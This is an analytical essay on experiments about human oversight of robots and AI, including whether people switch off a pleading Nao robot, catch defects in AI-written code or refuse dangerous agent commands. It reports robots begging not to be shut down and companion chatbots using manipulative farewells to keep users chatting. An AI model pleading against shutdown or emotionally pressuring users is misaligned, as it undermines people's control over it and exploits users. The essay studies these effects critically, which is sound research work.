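The objection did not slow down people with strongly negative attitudes to robots. This fits the view that feelings about the robot matter, though people who dislike robots may also care less about helping robot researchers. Fischer, who studies how people interact with robots, points out that laboratory studies attract people interested in new technology, so an employee whose manager has assigned her to work beside a robot may like it less than these students did and hesitate less to switch it off.

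People can seem reluctant to switch off a robot when they are only having difficulty with the controls. To shut Nao down, participants had to hold the button, since a short press produced only a status report. Of the 71 who tried, 35 needed more than one attempt and 11 needed help. Horstmann and colleagues counted attempts instead of successful shutdowns, and they timed people from the end of the robot's plea to the first press. If they had timed people until the robot shut down, they would have mistaken difficulty with the button for reluctance.

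### Pleading against an order

In Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi's *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (2024), the robot's plea contradicted what the experimenter wanted. The study had 106 students in Hungary complete a task with a Nao robot, with instructions to turn it off afterwards. As each student was about to do so, the robot said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark." Thirty-five students (33%) did not turn it off at that point.

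This is close to the 30% that Horstmann and colleagues found, even though the Hungarian students were ordered to switch the robot off and the German students were only given the option. In his doctoral thesis, *Certain psychological aspects of human-robot interactions* (2024), Őrsi concludes that a significant proportion of people (a third in his experiment) will obey such a request from a robot regardless of context. His evidence does not support so broad a claim. The 35 include students who told the experimenter that they did not know what to do, which is not the same as siding with the robot. After the experimenter assured them that the shutdown was safe and would not harm the robot, every student turned it off.

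The study also had no group with a silent robot, so nobody knows how many of the 35 would have paused anyway. The experimenter stayed in the room, behind a partition, and explained that the robot must not be left alone under any circumstances. A student who heard this could reasonably conclude that the robot was delicate and that she should check before pressing anything. In the interviews, six participants mentioned their inexperience, and one of them had been afraid of ruining the robot.

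Students who reported more tension after the plea were more likely to leave the robot on. Őrsi and colleagues suggest that these students may have been too shocked to act, or may have obeyed a robot that frightened them. But the tension questionnaire asked, among other things, how unsure students had been about turning the robot off, so the result partly reflects hesitant students later reporting their hesitation.

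The researchers also varied the students' role. Some had supervised the robot, some had worked with it as an equal, and others had only talked to it. Supervisors left it on about as often as equals did (10 of 35 and 13 of 38). The supervisors who turned it off did so faster, but those who left it on took longer to decide. Being in charge seems to have affected how quickly students decided more than whether they turned the robot off.

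### Hitting a robot with a mallet

Riddoch and Cross provide the most direct evidence about why people comply, because they asked participants for their reasons. Their 65 participants, aged 18 to 83, spent about ten minutes with Pepper, a humanoid robot 120 cm tall. They drew it, watched it do tai chi and told it what to put on a shopping list. Later the experimenter gave each participant safety goggles and a metal mallet, and explained that the robot would break safely and that the laboratory wanted to know what happens when someone has to hit and disable a robot, for example because it has malfunctioned. The participant's task was to hit the robot hard on the head once.

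The experimenter stopped people as soon as they stood up to do what they had been asked. Anyone who protested was told, "It's just part of the experiment," and only a third protest counted as a refusal.

All but three of the 65 participants agreed to hit the robot. But 37 said afterwards that they had not wanted to and had agreed because they thought it was an essential part of the experiment. Some did not want to spoil the research. One participant said they would have refused if asked to hit the experimenter's own robot while visiting the experimenter's home. This participant was making almost all of Orne's argument, describing a motive for complying that existed in the study but would have been absent elsewhere.

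Such cooperation helps to explain why people in experiments so rarely refuse to mistreat a robot. Horstmann and colleagues describe two earlier experiments by Bartneck and others. In one, a version of Milgram's obedience experiments, every participant gave a robot the maximum electric shock. In the other, every participant followed an instruction to destroy a small robot with a hammer.

Participants in the mallet study hesitated for many reasons:

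| What they mentioned | People (of 65) |
|---|---|
| Needing time to take in the task | 30 |
| The cost of the robot | 25 |
| Surprise at the mallet or its weight | 18 |
| Fear that the robot might react | 13 |
| Confusion about what the experimenter expected | 13 |
| Suspicion that the instruction was a joke | 6 |
| Suspicion that it was a test of their morality | 4 |
| Recalling Milgram's experiments | 3 |

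Sixteen people also reported some feeling of connection with the robot, and three people wondered whether they would have to pay for repairs. Empathy probably contributes to hesitation, since Riddoch and Cross cite an experiment in which people with high empathic concern took longer to strike a robot bug. But worrying about the cost can delay a participant just as long as pitying the robot, so hesitation time alone doesn't show the reason for the delay.

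Even agreement to hit the robot is ambiguous. Twenty people talked of giving it only a light tap, although the instruction was to hit it hard. The researchers counted them as willing because they stood up, but these participants were planning to disobey at least in part.

The reasons people gave afterwards for complying may be unreliable. The experimenter who had given the order also conducted the interviews, so participants may have said "I did it for your experiment" to be polite, or to excuse having agreed to attack a friendly robot. Others may not have known their reasons. Four people said that everything had happened so quickly that they followed the instructions without thinking, so they may have worked out any explanation later.

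The experimenter may also have suggested the most common answer by telling people who protested that hitting the robot was part of the experiment. Of the 62 people who agreed, 44 stood up without protesting, so at least 19 of the 37 who gave that answer did so without having heard the experimenter's reply. Five people also admitted that they had been excited about smashing something supposedly shatterproof, so not everyone was trying to look good.

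### When the robot gives the orders

Some researchers have had a robot give the orders. Őrsi and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which a robot resembling a famous person gave participants unethical instructions. Most hesitated and then obeyed. In another, from 2010, a robot persuaded people to undress and submit to a fake medical examination.

Neither result separates the effect of the robot's authority from that of the researcher's. Participants who obey a robot in a laboratory know that a researcher put it there and presumably approves of its requests. They can trust the researcher to prevent any harm, as Orne's students did when they reached for the snake.

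Researchers can compare how people respond to different versions of a robot. In a 2021 experiment by Saunderson and Nejat, also described by Őrsi and colleagues, a robot was better at changing people's answers in memory and attention tasks when it acted as an equal than when it acted as a superior who could punish them. Babel and colleagues (2024) asked 335 people online about a delivery robot that wanted priority at a lift, and found that people accepted it less when it violated their expectations by giving a command. *A Matter of Height* (2025) tests whether a robot's height, which researchers changed by adding or removing modules, affects people's willingness to volunteer for a tedious task at the robot's request.

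In experiments like these, the researcher's authority stays the same while the robot changes, so a difference between versions is evidence that the robot's manner or appearance matters. But the researcher's authority may account for most of the compliance in every version. To measure how much, an experimenter could tell half of the participants that the robot's requests are not part of the study and that ignoring them will not affect the results. If that half complied far less often than the other, it would mean that people had mostly been obeying the researcher.

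The plea that contradicted the experimenter's order comes closer to separating the two, because the Hungarian students could not do what both the robot and the experimenter asked. But a student might have suspected that the experimenter had scripted the plea, in which case she would have seen two conflicting messages from the same person and could sensibly have asked what to do.

### Recent work on robots and chatbots

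Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, studied the shutdown of a robot that did not plead to stay on. Forty students sorted screws for about two minutes while an industrial robotic arm moved as if it were interested in their work. A researcher then asked them to switch the arm off to prevent overheating. For half the students, all its motors cut out at once. For the other half, it slowly folded itself up first. Seventeen of the 20 who saw the sudden collapse described it negatively, often as dying, compared with 3 of the 20 who saw the arm fold.

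The movement probably caused the large difference between the groups, since both had the same instructions and interview. It is less certain that people spontaneously see a robotic arm as alive, although all 40 participants described its shutdown in human terms. Before the interview, they had filled in a questionnaire on how animate, likeable and intelligent the robot seemed, which may have suggested the idea. Oberlender and Erel name the good-subject effect as a limitation and tried to reduce it by telling participants that all answers were valuable. They did not measure reluctance to press the button, so their results show how a shutdown can upset people but not whether being upset deters them from shutting the robot down.

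Marketing Magazine's *Harvard Research Uncovers the Emotional Tactics Behind AI Chatbots* describes a study of companion apps that use emotional pressure when a user says goodbye. In an experiment with 3,300 adults, people stayed on average five times longer after a manipulative farewell than after a neutral one. According to The Star's *Harvard researchers just documented how AI emotionally manipulates people* (2025), farewells that seemed needy or controlling made people angry, and some stayed to push back or correct the chatbot. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed.

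Closing a chat is a much smaller step than shutting a system down, but the finding suggests that delay is not necessarily a sign of affection. A person who delays switching off a robot may also be arguing with it.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) draws on discussions in five Reddit forums about losing an AI companion. Users' reactions depended partly on whom they held responsible and whether they thought the loss was final. Because they were writing to other users, not an experimenter, their grief is harder to attribute to demand characteristics. However, their grief does not show that someone would refuse to switch off a companion that had become harmful.

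### Willingness to stop a machine that is doing harm

Doubts about these methods also apply to other research on human–robot interaction. Innes and Morrison (2020), in *Experimental studies of human–robot interaction*, examined 100 high-impact studies for experimental artefacts, including demand characteristics and the influence of experimenters' expectations. They found several frequent problems that could prevent researchers from generalising their results beyond the laboratory, and suggested that the field may need to rethink its methods.

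These experiments are informative about overrides only when someone in charge tells a worker to shut a machine down. They suggest that most people will do it, even if the robot begs, though some first ask whether they should. That is modestly reassuring for a factory. But the refund supervisor has to notice the fault, decide that it is serious and act without being told to, and none of these experiments tested whether people would.

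The people who left the robot on are no better guide to what someone supervising a shop's AI agent would do. Leaving Nao on for a few more minutes harmed nobody, so even slight pity, curiosity or a wish to please the researchers could have been reason enough. If an agent that was refunding customers twice made the same plea, its supervisor would have to weigh the plea against the shop's money. The 28-point gap between people who heard the plea and those who did not might then shrink to almost nothing, or it might persist if people found the plea persuasive. A researcher would have to vary both the plea and the harm to find out.

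When a machine can do damage quickly, an operator's hesitation matters whatever its cause. A thirty-second delay could be disastrous with an industrial robot but trivial with an agent that issues one refund an hour. A safety manager who wants to shorten the delay still needs to know its cause, and researchers can test possible causes one at a time. They could tell half of the participants that the robot is insured, or let half of them practise with the off button beforehand. If practice removed most of the delay, the manager should train operators on the controls and need not worry much about whether they feel sorry for the robot.

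## Experiments on supervising a faulty AI

Experiments on supervising a faulty AI resemble the refund supervisor's situation more closely than the robot experiments do. In these supervision experiments, the AI makes a mistake that nobody points out, and the participant has to find and reject it.

A participant who lets a mistake through has either failed to notice it or noticed it and not acted. Let n be the share of faults that people notice, and a the share of noticed faults that they then reject. Ignoring lucky guesses,

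detection rate = n × a

Researchers would record a detection rate of 14% whether people noticed 14% of faults and rejected all of those, or noticed every fault and rejected 14%. Demand characteristics can lower either the share of faults people notice or the share of noticed faults they reject. Someone who thinks the researchers only want finished work may stop reading closely and notice fewer faults. Someone else may spot a fault but not reject it because they assume the researchers want the AI left alone.

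### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes one of the largest of these experiments, a study of 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code, an AI agent the company sells. The agent writes software and runs commands on a computer. In manual mode, it shows a permission prompt before it runs a command, and the user approves or refuses. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

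Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a detection rate of 13.6%. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, but only about 5% did when it came after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used these results to justify changing the product's default so that software, instead of the user, reviews most commands in new sessions.

With so many testers, the sampling error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way. It is harder to say what the figure measures. A tester who read the dangerous command had good reasons to approve it anyway. The code was not hers, so she had nothing to lose. She could assume that nobody would let a paid stranger wreck a real system, and she would have been right, like the students who reached for Orne's snake. Her job was to complete a coding task, and refusing a command might have delayed it. Keeping her ignorant of the target behaviour does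 not remove any of these reasons, and it may have strengthened the last one, because someone in a coding study would naturally guess that the researchers are interested in the code.

But testers who knew they were being evaluated also had a reason to refuse, since approving a command they recognised as destructive could make them look incompetent. Demand characteristics could explain most of the approvals only if hundreds of testers saw the danger, ignored how approving it would look, and relied on the environment being safe. It seems at least as likely that most of them never read the command. In ordinary use, when people are working on their own code, they approve 97% of permission prompts.

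Anthropic reports only approvals and refusals, so we cannot tell from its figures whether n or a was low. The vendor that ran the sessions could have tested recognition by showing each tester five commands afterwards and asking which she had approved. Testers who picked out the dangerous one would have shown that they had noticed it. The time each tester spent on the prompt would also be informative, since nobody can read a long command in half a second.

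### Whether a constant demand could produce the decline

The fall from 17% to 5% looks like the best evidence against the demand reading. Suppose that testers would refuse a share B of dangerous commands without any pressure from the study, that B depends on how many prompts they have already seen, and that the study's cues shift the rate by a fixed amount s. Then

early rate − late rate = (B_early + s) − (B_late + s) = B_early − B_late

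and s drops out. A demand that is equally strong throughout the session can make every rate too low, but it cannot make the late rate lower than the early one.

The demand may have changed during the experiment, though. Fifty harmless prompts in an artificial environment could convince a tester that nothing there matters, even if she didn't assume so at the start. She probably also became more eager to finish. Alternatively, the cues may have made testers more careful while the evaluation was fresh in their minds, and less so later. In that case the early 17% is inflated, and the late 5% is closer to how they normally work.

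The refusal rate can also fall without anyone becoming less vigilant, if different kinds of people see the dangerous command early and late. Suppose 60% of testers are careful and refuse the command 25% of the time, whenever it appears, while the other 40% are hurried and refuse it 5% of the time. An early command reaches both groups, so 17% refuse it (0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 5%). If only hurried testers get through 50 prompts, 5% refuse a command that appears after that. These invented figures reproduce Anthropic's result exactly.

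Randomly assigning the position of the dangerous prompt would rule this out, provided everyone reached the assigned position. Anthropic does not say whether the position was random. It also does not say how many testers were in the late group, so the 5% could be much less precise than the overall figure.

The missing refusal rate for safe commands matters here too. If testers wrongly refused 3% of safe commands early on and 0.5% later, their d′ would be about 0.9 at both points, meaning they had become readier to click "approve" but could still tell dangerous commands from safe ones just as well. If they refused the same share of safe commands throughout, they got worse at telling the two apart. Shorter sessions might help in either case, but a reminder to be suspicious would address only the readiness to approve.

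Published commentary has accepted the study more readily than these gaps justify. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a post on his software blog, agreed that "confirmation fatigue is real" and did not question how the study placed the dangerous prompt. He did ask for more independent confirmation, but of Anthropic's separate claims about malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

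### Whether long sessions create the problem

A much smaller experiment from 2023 had already tested whether researchers cause over-reliance by making people repeat a task too many times. Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, pointed out that participants in such studies often make 20 to 50 decisions in a row, which could make them complacent. They had 47 people read 50 short biographies and choose each person's occupation from five options, with an AI prediction shown above the text. The prediction was wrong once in every block of five.

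As the series went on, participants agreed with the AI more, accepted more of its wrong predictions and spent less time on each biography. For those who finished in one sitting, the fitted line for over-reliance rises from about 47% in the first block to about 60% in the last. Time per biography fell from roughly 24 seconds to roughly 10.

This is firmer evidence of a decline within a session than Anthropic's, despite the tiny sample. Zhang and colleagues randomised the order of the blocks and of the biographies within them, and every participant saw a wrong prediction in every block. Harder errors or a different mix of people towards the end therefore cannot easily explain the rise.

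To test whether fatigue from the long sitting caused the over-reliance, the researchers split the series for some participants, who got five biographies at a time on their phones, with at least an hour between sessions. There was no clear difference between the two arrangements, and one analysis found more over-reliance among people with split sessions. Only those who had split sessions and saw no explanations of the AI's predictions became slightly less over-reliant over time, and with about a dozen people per group, that could easily be noise.

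The experiment leaves open whether study design provokes over-reliance. Participants complained about having ten separate sessions, so the split version may have been just as tiresome. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that people may come to trust an AI over time, however researchers present the tasks. Unlike irritation with a survey, that growing trust would also occur in a real job.

How much a long series matters also depends on the job. Classifying 50 biographies in a row is unlike the work of a doctor who consults an AI system twice a day. But Anthropic estimates that developers make dozens or hundreds of decisions a day under manual approval, so for them a long, dull series is a realistic part of the test.

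### Looking for a fault and missing it

Anthropic's testers may not have looked at the dangerous command. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) reports what people do when they are checking. Thirty-six participants, most of them intermediate programmers, used an AI coding agent on six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious defect that made an automatic check fail in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, which broke one of the written requirements but passed the check. The instructions explained that the check covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code.

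The refund supervisor's agent had to total a customer's charges. A suitable silent defect would have been ignoring refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round of three tasks. They then saw how their solutions had done, and in the second round they fixed 18 of 35. By following each attempt through logs, messages and video, the researchers could tell where it ended:

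| How the attempt ended | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as asking the agent to look over its code | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the one that was there | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect and did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

These counts allow separate estimates of n and a, which Anthropic's figures do not. Assuming that everyone who fixed a defect had recognised it, participants recognised the defect in 32 of the 71 tasks, so n is about 45%. They fixed 28 of those 32, so a is about 88%. The low overall rate of 39% therefore comes almost entirely from people not noticing the defect. In the other four tasks, participants may have been willing to fix the defect but not known how.

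The estimate has a weakness because Dissanayake and colleagues inferred recognition from what people did, so a participant who silently spotted a defect and let it pass would count as not having noticed it. They acknowledge that logs do not directly measure thoughts. But such a participant would also have had to hide what she knew in her ratings. Participants gave confidence ratings after 43 of the missed defects, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

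Compliance alone poorly explains these results. Participants who only wanted to give the researchers a finished task could have stopped when the automatic check passed, but in 65 of the 71 tasks they did more. Participants also wore glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that measured their pulse, and after each task they rated how thoroughly they had evaluated the agent's suggestions. A cooperative person would have concluded from these cues that the researchers wanted thoroughness. If the cues had any effect, they should have raised the detection rate, so the rate for unobserved work on the same tasks may be even lower.

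Skill also made a difference. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern is what one would expect if many participants were trying to fix the defects but could not, since wanting to please the experimenter does not help a beginner find the input that will expose an error.

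Motive still matters. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Part of that gap is time spent repairing code, but some people clearly tried less hard. One said that the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would check more if the work were serious. The same motive exists outside studies. Dissanayake and colleagues had earlier interviewed 12 other people about everyday AI use, and several said they also skipped checks on their own unimportant work.

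The improvement in the second round is harder to interpret. Participants made extra checks as often as before (in about 91% of tasks), but they recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. They may have learned what kind of error to look for, but they may also have guessed from the feedback what the study was about. One participant, who had felt sure of all three tasks but failed one, concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. A person who checks because she suspects a trap is responding to a demand characteristic, even though she catches more faults. Dissanayake and colleagues had no group that went into the second round without feedback, so they cannot separate the effect of suspicion from that of practice.

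Participants' alertness may not have lasted, whatever caused it. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious one, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, and the researchers call the result suggestive. If it holds up, a single correct answer from the agent is enough to relax people, and Anthropic's testers had sometimes seen 50 or more before the dangerous command.

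How hard the fault is to spot matters at least as much. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in another task. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) found a similar spread among 2,784 online workers, who checked figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves. Workers caught 82% of errors such as two swapped digits, about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, and 31% of errors they could see only by applying a rule from the instructions.

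The same people, with the same pay and wish to please, produced all three detection rates. Human oversight will look good in a study that seeds only swapped digits and hopeless in one that seeds only breaches of the rules. Either choice of faults could shift the detection rate more than any demand effect, so the rate is hard to interpret without a description of the faults.

### Seeing a fault and letting it pass

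Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to reject the AI's figure, without changing how hard the errors were to see. Every screen asked whether the figure was correct. Half of the workers only had to answer "incorrect" to reject it, while the other half also had to enter the right figure. Workers in the second group could avoid the extra work by answering "correct", even if they doubted the figure.

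Workers who had to supply a figure rejected fewer of the AI's suggestions. They missed more of its errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no worse. In signal detection terms, the extra work made them more reluctant to say "incorrect" without clearly making them worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. The missed errors look like people noticing faults and letting them pass to save effort, but the drop in wrong rejections probably came partly from workers who were about to reject a figure on a vague suspicion, looked for the right one, and found that the AI already had it.

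In a related test by Beck and colleagues, the first three figures were all correct for half of the workers and all wrong for the other half. Three errors in a row are an obvious hint that a study is about catching errors, yet both groups did about equally well on the remaining seven. The hint may have been redundant because the question on every screen already made clear what to look for. Demand cues may matter more in a study like Anthropic's, where nobody told the testers to look for dangerous commands.

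Even when researchers know what a participant wanted, they may be unable to tell whether the participant missed an AI's error or noticed it and did nothing. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) gave 360 people an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup. After choosing to withdraw, each participant asked an AI assistant for a letter cancelling the investment. For 60 of them, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended it and did not mention the change. These participants could send the letter, ask for changes or hold it back, and 45 sent it.

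Afterwards, 34 of the 45 said they wanted to suspend the investment, and 11 still said they wanted to cancel. The 11 seem not to have noticed that the letter they sent contradicted their stated decision, though they could also have noticed and not cared, because the money was imaginary. The answers of the other 34 are harder to explain. They may have read the letter and found that they preferred it, or sent it unread and adjusted their answer later. Some would have changed their minds anyway, since 26 of the 60 people whose assistant wrote exactly what they had asked for also changed theirs.

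Participants with the altered letter were no more likely than those with the faithful one to say that the assistant had questioned their decision, which suggests that many had not noticed the change. But Yang asked about people's intentions only after they had acted, and concludes that the data cannot show what they understood when they pressed "send". Asking participants what the letter said before they sent it would show what they understood, but it would also spoil the experiment by making everyone read the letter. A researcher could ask a random half of participants and measure how much the question changed what they sent.

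People can also follow an AI that has made no mistake they could notice. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts assess data with Claude Code and recommend whether to continue a programme. The programme gave advice to farms in a fictional agricultural cooperative, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). For each of four choices of method, a coin flip that the analysts did not know about decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if its advice had no effect.

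The coin flip rules out one kind of demand effect. The researchers had no preferred option, so analysts could not have been choosing one because the researchers seemed to prefer it. They could still have thought that a study of an AI agent called for taking the agent's advice. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts "were persuaded or went along". When justifying their choices afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. That fits persuasion somewhat better than politeness, because someone humouring the researchers would have had no reason to leave out the agent they were studying. It does not show over-reliance, however, because both options were defensible and an analyst with no strong view lost little by accepting a reasonable suggestion.

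### Paying people to be right

Paying people for accuracy should give them a reason to stop accepting bad output if they accept it because nothing is at stake or because they think the researchers want them to. Payment should make little difference if they believe the output or cannot tell that it is wrong.

Beck and colleagues offered half of their workers a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%, but it had no meaningful effect. The researchers suggest that people were already doing their best at a hard task, which would mean that lack of motivation was not the problem. They concede, though, that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach. For a worker of average ability, a one-in-ten chance of £0.75 is worth about 7.5p on top of the £1.95 for the task, which is too little to make most people reread a table of emissions data.

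In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) made the payment more direct. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants were given six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon. They could always decline to answer. Some could also consult an AI, but the researchers had chosen questions it would get wrong, so its advice was nearly always incorrect. In three of the experiments, half of the participants earned $0.10 for each correct answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

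In the experiment that reminded people of the payment at every question, the results were as follows:

| | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% |
| AI available, no payment | 2% | 11% |
| AI available, payment | 8% | 16% |

Payment reduced people's use of the AI from an average of 5.3 questions out of six to 4.5, and made those with access to it more accurate. So part of the deference without payment came from participants not caring enough, which partly supports critics of unpaid laboratory studies. But most of the AI's effect remained even with money at stake, when participants who could consult the AI declined only 8% of questions, compared with 41% for those who could not.

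That choice cost them money. If p is the chance that an answer is right, then answering is worth

$0.10 × p − $0.10 × (1 − p) = $0.10 × (2p − 1)

which is positive only when p is above one half. Paid participants with access to the AI got 16% of the questions right, declined 8% and so got about 76% wrong. They lost an average of 6 cents a question, or about 36 cents over the six. By declining every time they would have lost nothing. Those without the AI lost about 3 cents in all.

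Participants are unlikely to have given up 36 cents to please the researchers in a study that paid £0.30 for taking part. Mistaken belief is a better explanation. In an earlier experiment in the series, paid participants with access to the AI rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average. Someone who really had a 73.5% chance of being right could expect to gain nearly 5 cents by answering. Given what they believed, these participants were making a sensible bet, and the payment could not correct a belief they had no reason to doubt.

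Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI advice changes people's willingness to withhold judgement, not their capacity to do so. The effect of payment supports this for some answers, since people who were paid did better with the same bad advice available, but the conclusion is less convincing for the many remaining answers. A participant who did not know the colour of the turtle could not tell that the AI was wrong, and nobody had warned her that its advice would be poor. She may also have assumed that researchers would not supply a useless tool. That is an inference from the study's set-up, but employees make the same one about software their employer has bought.

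Payment also tells participants that the researchers want accuracy, which is itself a demand characteristic. The experiments hint that this message matters. In the experiment where participants heard about the payment only once, at the start, those with the AI declined to answer 1% of the time without payment and 2% with it. In a later experiment, where a reminder of the same payment appeared with every question, the figures were 2% and 8%. The later experiment had also dropped the confidence ratings, so the reminders may not account for the difference. A researcher could test the effect of the message alone by reminding some participants at every question that accuracy matters, without paying them extra for it.

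## How large demand effects are when researchers measure them

Researchers can measure a demand effect by telling some participants the hoped-for result and leaving others to guess. Several recent experiments do this with a method from *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018). Participants usually changed their behaviour only a little when told, though some studies found much larger shifts. None of these experiments gave participants an AI system to stop or switch off, so their results apply to override studies only by analogy.

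### Separating the treatment from the demand

Suppose researchers want to know whether people override an AI agent more often after a warning that it makes mistakes. They show the warning to a random half of the participants. Let Y(t, d) be the override rate, where t is 1 for people who see the warning and 0 for people who do not, and d is what participants believe the researchers want. The warning may change that belief from d0 to d1. Then

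Y(1, d1) − Y(0, d0) = [Y(1, d0) − Y(0, d0)] + [Y(1, d1) − Y(1, d0)]

The left side is the difference the researchers observe. The first bracket is the treatment effect at fixed demand, which is how much the warning would raise the override rate if it did not change anyone's ideas about what the researchers want. The second bracket is the demand effect, which is the further change because the warning also leads people to think the researchers want overrides.

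Both brackets contain Y(1, d0), the override rate if people saw the warning but had the same ideas about the study as people who did not see it. Researchers cannot observe this rate, because the warning also changes people's ideas about the study. Suppose 20% of people override the agent without the warning and 36% with it, a difference of 16 percentage points. If Y(1, d0) is 31%, 11 of those points come from the warning itself and 5 from demand. If Y(1, d0) is 20%, all 16 come from demand. Random assignment does not solve this problem, because the warning itself creates the demand.

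de Quidt and colleagues give an invented example from the dictator game, in which a participant decides how much of a sum of money to give to someone else. Their participant would naturally give $4 out of $10 whether or not the recipient knows that anyone is making a choice. When the recipient knows, he guesses that the researchers want generosity and gives $5. When the recipient does not know, he guesses that they want selfishness and gives nothing. The researchers observe a $5 effect that consists entirely of demand.

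The control group in this example also feels a demand, so de Quidt and colleagues compare each group with people who feel none. If n stands for no perceived demand, their version is

Y(1, d1) − Y(0, d0) = [Y(1, n) − Y(0, n)] + [Y(1, d1) − Y(1, n)] − [Y(0, d0) − Y(0, n)]

If demand effects are equal in the two groups, they cancel out when the groups are compared, just as a constant demand would in the comparison of early and late refusals by Anthropic's testers. Each group's override rate would still be wrong, which matters to an employer who wants to know how often supervisors will stop a faulty agent.

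### Bounding the effect

De Quidt and colleagues measure demand effects by telling some participants that the researchers expect them to do more of something than they normally would, and telling others that the researchers expect them to do less. They then compare the two groups' behaviour. If the study's own cues are weaker than these messages, the behaviour of people who feel no demand must lie between that of the two groups.

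An invented study of the AI warning would need four groups, with override rates such as these:

| | Told that researchers expect fewer overrides | Told that researchers expect more overrides |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 16% | 26% |
| Warning | 30% | 41% |

Without demand effects, the override rate is between 16% and 26% for people who see no warning and between 30% and 41% for people who see one. The warning therefore raises the rate by at least 30 − 26 = 4 points and at most 41 − 16 = 25 points. Because the lower bound is above zero, the researchers can conclude that the warning increases overrides, but they cannot tell whether the increase is large enough to make the warning worthwhile. If the lowest possible rate with the warning had been 24% instead of 30%, the lower bound would have been −2 points, and demand effects could have explained the whole difference. Sampling error widens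 the range further.

The bounds are wrong if too many people do the opposite of what the researchers ask. To see how common this is, de Quidt and colleagues had people make a choice about giving or investing, then make it again after a strongly worded request. About 65% changed their choice in the requested direction, 30% kept it the same, and 5% changed it in the opposite direction.

The bounds are also wrong if the message is too weak to outweigh the cues already in the study. In de Quidt and colleagues' model, participants combine the two as evidence about what the researchers want. Let p be how informative the study's own cues seem and q how informative the message seems, each between 0 and 1. If the cues suggest that the researchers want more overrides and the message says they expect fewer, the participant's belief is

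(p − q) / (1 − pq)

on a scale from −1 (certain that they want fewer) to 1 (certain that they want more). Suppose p is 0.5. A message with q = 0.3 leaves the belief at about 0.24, so the participant still leans towards overriding, and a rate that should be a lower bound is too high. A message with q = 0.8 moves the belief to −0.5, and the bound works. In an override study with a large red button and an obvious error in the practice round, p may be high, and a mild message might not be enough.

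De Quidt and colleagues used two wordings. The weak one only states what the researchers expect, while the strong one begins "You will do us a favor if you". They think the weak wording is more informative than the cues in a typical experiment, and recommend the strong one where demand is a major worry. The strong wording is safer but gives wider bounds, which may not be useful.

### Experiments that found small effects

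De Quidt and colleagues tried the method on 11 tasks in seven online experiments with about 19,000 people. With the weak wording, the group pushed up and the group pushed down differed by 0.13 standard deviations on average, and in most tasks the difference was not statistically significant. With the strong wording, the average difference was 0.6 standard deviations, ranging from 0.23 to 1.06 across tasks.

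In one task, people pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes, either for a flat fee or for an extra cent per 100 points. The estimated effect of the extra pay on effort was between 0.67 and 0.75 standard deviations with the weak wording, and between 0.23 and 1.21 with the strong wording. Both ranges exclude zero, so demand alone cannot explain the finding that people work harder when paid for results, but the size of the effect is very uncertain under the strong wording.

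The weak wording may not be strong enough. De Quidt and colleagues compared it with five earlier dictator-game studies, four that varied how anonymous people were and one that varied whether a white foreigner was present in a laboratory in Sierra Leone. These changes altered giving by about 21% on average, compared with 17% for the weak wording and 42% for the strong. De Quidt and colleagues find this reassuring, and some of the 21% is probably a direct effect of anonymity rather than demand. Still, the comparison suggests that ordinary features of a laboratory can affect giving about as much as an explicit statement of what the researchers expect.

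Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, tested whether a dishonest researcher could use demand to reverse a result. In four standard comparisons from behavioural economics, they used the strong wording to push the two sides in opposite directions. In one comparison, matching people's donations to a food bank increased what the food bank received by $7.65 per participant when the researchers made no request. When they asked people to give less with matching and more without it, the increase was still $6.20.

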